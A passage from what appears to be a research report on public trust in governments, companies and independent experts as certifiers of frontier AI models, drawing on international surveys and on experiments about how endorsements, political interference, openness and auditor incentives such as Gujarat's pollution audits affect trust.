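A made-up example shows how the two findings can both be true. Suppose that in country A 80% of people trust the government, and that 40% of those who trust it are hopeful about its AI, against 10% of the rest. The hopeful share overall is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. In country B only 30% trust the government, and 55% of those who trust it are hopeful, against 25% of the rest. The overall share is 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 25%, also 34%. Within each country, people who trust the government are far more likely to be hopeful than those who don't. The two countries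 are still equally hopeful overall, because country B's lower trust is offset by its people being more hopeful about AI at each level of trust.

Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy, and the reverse inference can mislead too. Someone who saw only the two national averages would conclude that trust in government is unrelated to hopes for its AI, which is false for every person in the example. The individual data alone might suggest that a government could make its public keener on AI by becoming more trusted, but country A shows that a trusted government can have a sceptical public.

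Real countries can resemble A and B for several reasons. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples to the question of whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and describes two routes to a favourable view. Some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it. Others may welcome it because they think existing institutions are corrupt or incompetent and imagine a machine as a cleaner substitute. The data can't show how common each route is, because nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace a particular institution. The difference matters for certification, since a person who likes AI because they think officials are corrupt has no reason to care about an official's certificate.

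In spring 2026, 67% of Danes tended to trust their national parliament, against 25% of Romanians (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026, *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*). Yet in a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, Romanians scored 4.1 out of 7 on trust in AI and Danes 3.8. The comparison gives no sign that trust in the state leads to trust in AI, though two countries can't establish a general rule, and the Romanian sample contained more people with degrees than the Danish one.

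National averages also hide how much trust varies within a country. Cologna and colleagues found that differences between countries account for about 17% of the variation in trust in scientists, and differences among people in the same country account for the rest. On Edelman's index, which averages trust in business, government, the media and nongovernmental organisations, Americans in the top quarter of incomes score 29 points higher than those in the bottom quarter. A certifier that looked only at the national average would not know which people it had failed to convince.

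The OECD also tested which attitudes go with hope about government AI when age, education, country and other opinions are held constant. The belief that the government will regulate new technologies appropriately had the strongest link. People who held it were confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people who did not. Trust in the national government and in the civil service had weaker links. The OECD sees potential for a virtuous cycle, in which better governance makes people more hopeful about AI and good use of AI then raises trust. A single round of interviews can't show that, because people who think well of the government in general will tend to answer all of these questions favourably.

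### Panels, scales and wording

All three surveys relied mainly on online questionnaires, which leave out people without internet access. They drew on panels of people who had agreed to answer surveys, and used quotas to match the population by age, sex and similar traits. Quotas don't correct for attitudes, so the samples still miss people too suspicious of institutions to join a panel. The figures may therefore overstate trust, and the missing people are among those a certifier would find hardest to persuade. In India, Nigeria and several other countries, Cologna and colleagues offered the questionnaire only in English or French, which probably overrepresented educated people.

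Differences in how people answer surveys also weaken comparisons between countries. People in some countries tend to agree or to pick high numbers on any scale, while people in others keep to the middle. On Edelman's overall index, China and the United Arab Emirates scored 80 in 2026, the United States 47 and Japan 38. Some of that gap may reflect these habits, and in countries without free speech some may reflect caution about criticising the government to a stranger. When Cologna and colleagues tested their own scale for this problem, the four qualities grouped together in the same way everywhere. But the scale failed the stricter tests needed to treat a score of 3.5 in one country as equal to 3.5 in another. Comparing ratings within one country, such as competence against openness, is safer.

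Small changes in wording can also have large effects on reported trust. In 2021, when the OECD asked about the "central government", many Japanese respondents gave neutral answers or none. In 2025 it asked instead about the state's administrative bodies, and the share expressing trust was 22 points higher. Part of the rise may be real, but the new phrase also brings to mind offices and officials more than politicians. A public AI institute must likewise choose which of these to bring to mind when it describes itself.

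Survey results also depend on the cut-off for trust. According to *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, 18% of the world's population reported high trust in scientists in 2018. Much of the gap between that figure and Edelman's 76% comes from what each survey counts as trust.

People who trust an institution in general may also not trust it with a particular task. In the same OECD survey, 52% thought that a public agency would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, but only 32% were confident that agencies using AI would protect personal data from unauthorised access or misuse. The questions differ slightly, but the 20-point gap suggests that people reconsider when the task is technical and new. Certifying a frontier model is newer and more technical than handling personal data. Lucau and colleagues cite a consistent finding from the KPMG study. Across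 all its countries, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was confidence in the organisations that develop AI and the rules that govern it, which is narrower than trust in parliament or the courts.

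## Whom people trust to regulate and test AI

Pollsters in dozens of countries have asked whom people trust to regulate AI, and a few American surveys since 2025 have asked who should test AI models or judge whether they are safe. The answers depend heavily on the job described. People tend to trust governments more than companies to test a model or rule on its safety, but less to build or use one.

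### Trust in one's own government

In spring 2025, the US-based Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that, across the 25 countries, a median of 55% had at least some trust and 32% did not. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece.

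Ipsos put a similar question to 23,216 adults in 30 countries at almost the same time. On average, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 48% trusted companies that use AI to keep their data safe, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. Trust in government ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. These 2025 figures appear to be the most recent, since the latest edition of Ipsos' *AI Monitor* lists trust in government regulation as a topic of the previous year's survey.

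The two surveys' overall results nearly match, but their national results differ. About two-thirds or more of Germans, Dutch people and Australians trusted their country in the first survey, while 49%, 48% and 46% trusted their government in the second. The gap was 24 points in India and 13 in the United States. Differences in how the pollsters recruit respondents may explain part of this, and so may the wording. A German asked about "Germany" may think of courts and regulators, whereas "government" suggests the current ministers. The OECD found a similar effect in Japan when it stopped asking about the "central government".

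Pew's American polls support this explanation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and that by February 2026 the figure was 67%. The 25-country survey, conducted between those two polls, asked about the country instead of its government, and only 47% of Americans expressed distrust. Opinion may have shifted when Donald Trump took office in January 2025, but it would be surprising if distrust had fallen 15 points and then risen 20.

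In the Ipsos survey, 39% of people in Great Britain trusted the government to regulate AI, the fourth-lowest share of the 30 countries. UK AISI would start from a weak position if the public saw it simply as part of the government. However, the question was about regulation, which the institute does not do.

People who worry about AI also trust regulators less. In 19 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people more excited than concerned about AI in daily life were more likely to trust their country to regulate it, and in Greece the gap was 35 points. A government certifier would therefore have the most difficulty reassuring the people who are most worried about AI.

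In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were also more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats and Republicans in the United States switched positions after the change of president.

| Share with little or no confidence in … | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
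| the US government to regulate AI effectively: Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| the US government to regulate AI effectively: Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly: Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly: Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Trust in information from federal agencies followed the same pattern over those two years. But most Republicans lacked confidence in the government on AI even when their own party ran it, so majorities of both parties would doubt an American government certificate. Views of companies have also become partisan. The parties agreed about them in 2024 but were 12 points apart two years later.

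Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, despite low confidence in it. *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows* (Weingarten, 2026) reports on a University of Pennsylvania survey in which nearly two-thirds, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Combined with the 67% who lack confidence in the government, this implies that roughly a third of Americans or more want it to do more to regulate AI but doubt it will do so well.

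### Trust in other countries' regulators

A certificate would be more useful if people in other countries accepted it. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* finds that, across the same 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trust the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trust in the EU is nearly as high in non-member countries (a median of 48%) as in the nine member states surveyed (54%). Americans are about as likely to trust the EU (43%) as their own country (44%).

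Trust varies widely around these medians. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trust the United States on AI, while most European publics do not. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trust China, but in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia more people trust it than distrust it.

Much of people's trust in a country or bloc to regulate AI reflects their general opinion of it. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trust it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the equivalent figures for the EU are 61% and 17%. Trust also differs by ideology, with the right trusting the United States more and the left trusting the EU more. In Australia, 53% of people on the right and 15% on the left trust the United States. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left and 61% on the right trust the EU. In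 Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist AfD trust the EU, compared with 78% of everyone else.

An Australian on the left might therefore doubt an American certificate before knowing anything about the tests behind it, and an AfD supporter might doubt a European one. In the Bayes calculation, a second certifier added the most when its motives differed from the first's. Passes from both an American and a European body would probably convince more people than either pass alone, because people who doubt one body often don't doubt the other.

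### What kind of oversight people prefer

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The researchers, from the University of Melbourne, ran the study independently, but the accounting firm KPMG paid for part of it. KPMG sells assurance, meaning independent checks on what organisations claim about themselves, so it had a commercial interest in how people answered questions about outside checks.

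In the survey, 76% of respondents agreed that international law should regulate AI. Joint regulation by industry, government and regulators had 71% support, regulation by the government or existing regulators 69%, by the industry itself 65%, and by a dedicated, independent AI regulator 64%. People could agree with every option, and many clearly did, so the figures measure acceptance more than preference. Respondents also knew little about existing regulation, since 83% were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country.

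The survey by Gillespie and colleagues also measured confidence in organisations "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". Universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations ranked highest, with 78% to 88% of people reporting at least moderate confidence in them. The figures for big technology companies were 64% in advanced economies and 84% in emerging ones, and those for governments were 58% and 65%. A public AI institute could belong at either end of this ranking, and the survey can't show where people would put it.

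Respondents then considered eight safeguards, and on average 83% agreed that a given safeguard would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The most popular was the right to keep one's data out of the system, at 86%. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%. That finding does little to help KPMG's business, which makes it more believable.

It is also the closest the study comes to showing whether certificates work, but it is far from proof. Someone can be more willing to trust a system and still not trust it, and people tend to agree with survey statements that sound reasonable. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one kind of AI to answer about: generative AI, medical AI, hiring software or AI in general. The question was about trusting such a system in use, so the answers may not carry over to a certificate about dangerous abilities such as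 help with cyberattacks. The trend is more encouraging for certifiers. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the average share of people who said safeguards would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% to 80% in two years, and the United Kingdom had one of the largest increases.

### Who should test a model, and who should judge it

In a spring 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, Gallup asked Americans who should run safety tests before companies release AI systems. Of those surveyed, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. The first two figures add up to 120%, so respondents could choose more than one answer, and at least 20% must have chosen both experts and the government. A government institute staffed by scientists might satisfy those people, and so might a government-licensed private laboratory.

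Only 16% of the same respondents would let each company set its own rules, less than half the share who would let each company run tests. Rules from the government had 54% support, and rules that companies agree on among themselves had 53%.

A year later, *AI Governance*, by the American nonprofit Fathom, also found that people trusted outsiders most, though by a smaller margin. Asked whom they trusted to ensure "guardrails" for AI, 71% said they trusted independent experts, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials.

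Neither result shows that people would trust a particular group of experts. Most people would prefer an independent judge to a partial one, so the word "independent" accounts for much of the favourable response. A real certifier would have to persuade the public that it is independent, and a sceptic could point out that METR relies on companies for access, that commercial auditors are paid fees, or that UK AISI answers to a minister.

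The poll question closest to certification appeared in June 2026, during a dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic over one of its models. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports on a survey that asked 1,690 adults whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe". Of these, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Among those who chose, about two in three picked the government.

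The large undecided group is probably the most important result. In the same month, 68% of American adults told Gallup (2026) they were very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI. People can evidently feel well informed about AI without following a public argument over whether a model is safe. A certifier would be asking people to trust its judgement on that question, and many of those it wanted to reach would not know it had made one.

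Both choices in the Verasight question were parties to the dispute, so respondents could not choose a neutral third party. Yet 89% of the same sample supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release.

For *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* (August 2026), Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates large companies, asked 1,000 adults who should monitor AI safety and gave them a longer list of options. Of these adults, 23% chose a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. Another 18% chose a coalition of AI industry leaders, 13% an international board of industry experts, and 11% an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress, while 20% were not sure. Just Capital at one point attributes the first three figures to daily AI users, but they appear to describe all adults, since it later gives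 the industry coalition 18% overall and 29% among daily users.

The FDA-style agency, the option most like a public certifier, led the list with less than a quarter of the sample. The three industry options together drew 42%, so campaigners for either a federal agency or industry oversight could cite the survey as support. The sample consisted of online volunteers, so no margin of error can be calculated.

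In the Just Capital survey, 72% of respondents supported pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in the models.

In spring 2025, Sargent and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options also included joint bodies. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of the people who picked some form of oversight, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The US government and private firms each received moderate support.

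Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but a person who distrusted every option would have given the same answer. Respondents rated the importance of monitoring advanced AI on a ten-point scale, and each extra point was associated with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. Respondents who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI tended to support the US government and American firms instead. An international certifier could therefore expect more support from people who care most about safety than from people who see AI mainly as a contest with China.

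The RAND question is about running AI systems, though, and a body that both ran and certified a model would be checking its own work. Someone might reasonably want a partnership to run the most powerful systems and a separate organisation to test them.

### How wording changes the result

The table compares support for governments and companies in five questions. The first covers the advanced economies in the Melbourne study, and the other four come from American polls.

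| Job described in the question | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and use AI in the public interest (2024–25) | 58% | 64% (big technology companies) |
| Ensure guardrails for AI (2026) | 51% (federal agencies) | 61% |
| Run safety tests before release (2025) | 48% | 37% |
| Decide whether one model is safe (2026) | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |
| Have the final say when they disagree about safety (2026) | 49% | 16% |

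People trust companies more than governments to build and use AI, but they trust governments more to test it, judge it and settle disputes. Two other polls fit this pattern. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans gave AI companies a net trust score of −14 for using AI responsibly (the share who trust them minus the share who don't), which was still higher than the federal government's score. GovAI (2019), a research group on AI policy, found that Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI, and trusted universities and the military most to build it.

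People rate companies above officials at making AI work because companies know how to do it, but they trust companies less to check their own models because a company has an obvious interest in the result. The guardrails question fits this explanation less well, perhaps because engineers install guardrails and the word makes people think of a technical task. Quoted alone, that result would suggest that Americans prefer companies to federal agencies as overseers, while the Verasight dispute question would suggest the opposite.

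Survey results also depend on whether people can answer "I don't know." In the Verasight survey, 89% supported independent review, but that question apparently had no unsure option, since its four published answers, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%. Other questions in the survey had one, and 33% to 56% of people chose it. Some of the 89% would presumably have done so too. Support for independent review is surely broad, but it is much less clear how many people have thought about it.

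Mentioning drawbacks can also reduce support, though it doesn't always. Fathom found that 86% of Americans still rated trust and verification as important when the question added that verification might slow innovation. But respondents split on whether companies should have to verify that AI is safe for children before launch or could release it sooner and monitor it. Certification before release had no clear majority even on child safety, the public's top priority.

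International oversight loses support faster. In Fathom's poll, 83% favoured slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, until people understand the risks better. But only 49% chose international coordination over keeping full US control, which 41% chose, and Republicans preferred US control. The RAND question did not present a multinational partnership as a loss of US control, so it probably overstates how many Americans would accept a foreign inspector's verdict on an American model.

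Some of these polls come from organisations that want a particular answer. Fathom takes money from philanthropists, not companies, but it campaigns for a formal role for outside experts and interprets its results as a mandate for one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on the most advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how such AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three answers, and AI companies came fourth. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* presents these findings as evidence of a gulf between the companies' plans and the public's wishes.

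An advocate's poll can still be accurate. Gallup, which does not campaign on the issue, found almost the same share in favour of independent experts as Fathom did, though with a wider lead over the alternatives. The two advocates' polls differ on government, with national regulators ranking above independent scientists in the Future of Life Institute's poll but 20 points below independent experts in Fathom's. The Future of Life Institute asked about steering a technology's development and Fathom asked about ensuring guardrails, so the difference may again come from the task each poll asked about and not from the sponsor.

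### The missing question

None of these surveys included a question about an organisation that tests frontier models, such as UK AISI, the US center or METR, or about the commercial auditors that California and Illinois want developers to use. The closest was Verasight's question about "the U.S. government", a term that could mean the president, a security agency or the Commerce Department's testers.

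This gap matters where a certificate would depend on public opinion. Trust in "the government" or in "independent experts" is only a rough guide to how strongly people would suspect UK AISI of fixing a result, since the institute could plausibly count as either. In the Fathom poll, trust in the two differs by 20 points.

The dispute in September 2026 over the British institute's access to American models might have damaged the institute's reputation, or improved it by making the institute look independent of Washington. Nobody can tell which, because nobody had measured what the public thought of the institute beforehand.

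Pollsters could fill much of the gap cheaply. They could describe UK AISI to half of a sample as a government body and to the other half as a research institute staffed by scientists, both of which are true. They could then ask everyone whether they would rely on its finding that a model is dangerous, and whether they would rely on its finding that a model is safe. Most respondents would probably say they had never heard of the institute. The difference between the two halves would show how much the public's distrust of government extends to it, and comparing answers to the two questions would show whether people believe its warnings more readily than its reassurances.

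## Experiments on what builds and destroys trust in experts and auditors

Polls can show how much people trust an institution but rarely why, because people who trust it also differ from those who don't in politics, age and much else. A randomised experiment assigns people by lot to read different descriptions, so a large gap in trust between the groups almost certainly comes from the descriptions. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on a body that tests frontier models. The closest evidence comes from experiments on AI regulation, a scientific journal, health authorities and pollution auditors.

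### Which kind of AI regulation people choose

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint design, in which respondents choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. One proposal might aim to protect people's safety, come from government authorities and apply nationally, and the other might aim to promote innovation, come from technology firms and apply internationally. Each respondent compared nine pairs, covering AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected a proposal's chance of being chosen.

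Respondents preferred proposals aimed at safety to those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, about 56% to 44%. They also preferred rules written by government authorities to rules written by technology firms, and international rules to national ones, but each of these gaps was about a quarter as large.

Respondents in all seven countries preferred safety, though in China the gap was too small to rule out chance. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred that governments write the rules, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. International rules were more popular in five countries, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans were undecided. An international certifier would therefore have the least popular support in the two countries whose companies build most of the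 leading models.

Many respondents probably had no settled view on who should write the rules. The preference for government grew by three to four points after the first set of questions, an increase about as large as the average preference. Respondents also picked whichever proposal came first on the screen 55.8% of the time, so order mattered almost as much as safety. The random design keeps the order effect from biasing the results.

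Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment measured support for rules, not trust in a body, and did not vary a regulator's independence, funding or openness. If the result carries over to testing bodies, a certifier's stated purpose would matter more to the public than whether it is national or international. The US center replaced "safety" with "innovation" in its name in 2025, and Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety in the experiment.

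### When experts take sides in an election

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how learning of this affected readers. Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults online in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot of the article, and half read about the journal's new visual design. All then rated the journal and American scientists in general.

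The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement, measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. A fall of 0.85 would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 20th percentile.

| Statement | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
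| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (could be chance) |

The gains among Biden supporters were much smaller than the losses. In a population split evenly between the two camps, average trust in the journal's knowledge would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations. The endorsement did not noticeably change opinions of either candidate.

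Trump supporters who read about the endorsement also became less willing to use the journal. As the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had not read about the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 23% of those who had.

Trust in the journal's knowledge fell even further than trust in its impartiality, although an endorsement isn't evidence of how well a journal understands vaccines. This may be partly because Trump supporters already doubted its impartiality and had less trust left to lose. Still, a testing institute shouldn't assume that people would keep trusting its competence if they came to see it as partisan.

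Zhang also asked participants beforehand how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had been sure of one. Bayes' rule predicts this, because people who already suspected the journal of partisanship learned less from the message. If the message had only made people think about politics, their earlier expectations should not have mattered.

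The experiment measured reactions minutes after a prominent message, so we can't tell from it how long the damage lasts or how much the real endorsement caused. The act it tested was also unusually partisan. Zhang contrasts it with a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. A testing institute would probably lose much less trust by recommending a law than by backing a party.

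### When politicians change what an agency publishes

Ministers are more likely to interfere with an institute's findings than to make it endorse a candidate. The best recent test of this comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which in November 2025 replaced a web page stating that vaccines do not cause autism with one presenting a link as possible, despite a large body of research against it. The University of Erfurt attributes the change to pressure from the Trump administration. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the agency's chief medical officer that August, said its scientists had no part in the decision, according to *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota.

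Psychologists led by the University of Vienna then ran an online experiment with 2,989 American adults, as LISAvienna reports. One group read the old text, another read the new one, and a third served as a comparison. Those who read the new text rated vaccines as riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and were more likely to accept conspiracy theories and selective use of research, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026).

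Zhang told participants about a political act but left the journal's science unchanged. The Vienna team changed the scientific message and tested only the effect of the new wording, not of knowing that politicians had ordered it. Readers of the new page still trusted the agency less. A certifier might therefore lose trust if a minister softened its reports, even if nobody leaked the story, at least where readers can tell that the text conflicts with what they have heard elsewhere. Few people have heard anything about the safety of a new AI model, so they would be less likely to notice a distorted report on one.

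Neither experiment shows what happens when people learn that a politician overruled a technical body's finding. The loss of trust might be larger than in either experiment and would probably depend on whether people supported the politician.

### Openness about bad news

A certifier must also decide how much to publish about a model's weaknesses. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) studied a similar choice in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. Their experiments included more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine, and others read specific information, either favourable or unfavourable.

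Specific unfavourable facts about a vaccine made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. By analogy, a certifier that listed the tests a model had failed would reduce use of the model but strengthen its own reputation. A developer that pays for a certificate therefore has a reason to want vaguer wording.

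Two randomised trials, summarised by The Communication Initiative, suggest that this temptation is real. They compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and the quality of the evidence. The first, in April 2021, tested vaccine messages on 2,928 British adults, and the second included messages about nuclear power. Readers found the balanced messages at least as trustworthy, and more so if they had started out neutral or hostile. Yet the persuasive message about nuclear power produced stronger support than the balanced one, even though readers trusted it less. A company that wants quick sales could therefore reasonably prefer persuasion, but a certifier should prefer balance because it needs sceptics to believe it in the long run.

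Openness also limits the damage when a body turns out to be wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 328 British adults read a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. One group read a confident version, the other a version that admitted uncertainty, and both then read conflicting information. Trust in the government fell 0.34 standard deviations further in the group that had read the confident version, and that group's intention to get vaccinated also fell further. The sample was small, and the true difference in trust could plausibly lie between 0.12 and 0.56.

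An AI certifier should expect to eventually face information that conflicts with its certificates. In the earlier Bayes example, a model that passed an honest test still had about an 8% chance of being unsafe. If a body certified 20 such models, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be about 82%. If its certificates had stated the error rate, the body could cite that rate when a certified model turned out to be unsafe.

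Stressing uncertainty did lower trust in the CDC experiment, but there the agency described a question as uncertain when the evidence was clear. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, a co-author at the University of Copenhagen, recommends that authorities convey uncertainty in proportion to the whole body of evidence. That is harder with frontier models, because researchers disagree about how much a clean test result proves. A certifier could at least publish its reasons for the level of confidence it claims.

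### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He gave 103 college students descriptions of 45 possible news events at a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would change their trust in the managers. Bad events, such as falsified records, had far more influence than good ones, such as a good safety record. Slovic attributed this partly to bad events being specific and visible, while good management mostly consists of nothing happening. The only reassuring event with a strong effect was the creation of a local advisory board with the legal power to shut the plant down.

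Slovic's students were predicting their own reactions, which people may do poorly, and those reactions may have reflected a dislike of nuclear power more than a general rule about trust. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested the second possibility in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), asking 396 British respondents about events involving genetically modified food. Bad events again had more influence overall. But people with clear views for or against such food interpreted events to fit those views, and only people in the middle still gave more weight to bad news. Most people would probably be in the middle about an AI certifier, since most have no opinion of any testing body.

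Zhang's experiment measured actual trust rather than predictions, and its results fit Slovic's claim well. The loss among Trump supporters was about eight times the gain among Biden supporters. The test isn't clean, though, because the two groups differed in more than their reaction to the news, and Biden supporters already trusted the journal more, which left less room for a rise. The experiments by Petersen and colleagues count against a strong version of the claim, since a single candid message raised trust in health authorities. Neither Zhang's experiment nor these tested reputations built over years.

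Bayes' rule can explain why the asymmetry appears in some cases and reverses in others. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a reader thinks a testing body is 80% likely to be independent of ministers, and then learns that a minister announced a result before the testers had finished. If that would happen in 2% of years at an independent body and 50% of years at a controlled one, the reader's estimate drops to 14%. A year without such an incident would raise it only to 89%.

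Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a body is independent, and the body then publishes a finding that embarrasses its own government. If an independent body would do this in 30% of years and a controlled one in 2%, the reader's estimate rises to 79%. A year without such a finding lowers it only to 15%. Surprising events, good or bad, change the reader's mind most. A trusted body can therefore lose more from one scandal than it gains from a quiet year, but a distrusted body can recover quickly by doing something a controlled body almost never would. Slovic's exception fits this account, because managers with something to hide would be unlikely to let local people close their plant.

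How real agencies' reputations have fallen and recovered is a matter for before-and-after polls, which cover years where these experiments cover minutes.

### Changing how auditors work

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence on what makes auditors honest. Its experiment changed the institution itself, whereas the experiments described so far changed what people read about an institution.

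Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, nobody could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) per audit, while an audit of a typical textile plant should have cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

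The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on the 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to the new system for 2009 and 2010, and the rest continued as before. In the new system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, from a central fund, so a factory could neither dismiss its auditor nor pay less for an unwelcome report. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings, unannounced, usually within about ten days. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average fee the same.

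To compare the two systems, the researchers also re-checked some factories still audited under the old rules, without warning their auditors. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, one of the main air pollutants, but the re-checks found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract no attention.

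| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | about 5 points |

False reports of compliance, shown in the last row, fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution in the factories that the new rules covered, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

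Factories responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the overall effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

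Almost all the improvement from honest reports came from the worst polluters, because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator usually sent a letter when a factory slightly exceeded a limit, but when a factory exceeded one more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of its actions. A truthful AI audit might likewise change little if a developer could fail it without consequence.

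### Why the parts of the reform belong together

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If the fee rises but nobody checks the work, an auditor can pocket the difference or pass it back to the factory. If someone checks the work but the factory still picks the auditor, lenient auditors still win customers. Random assignment alone fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measurement. They estimate that proper sampling added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs while the new fee added 21,000 to its income, so honest work didn't pay better on average.

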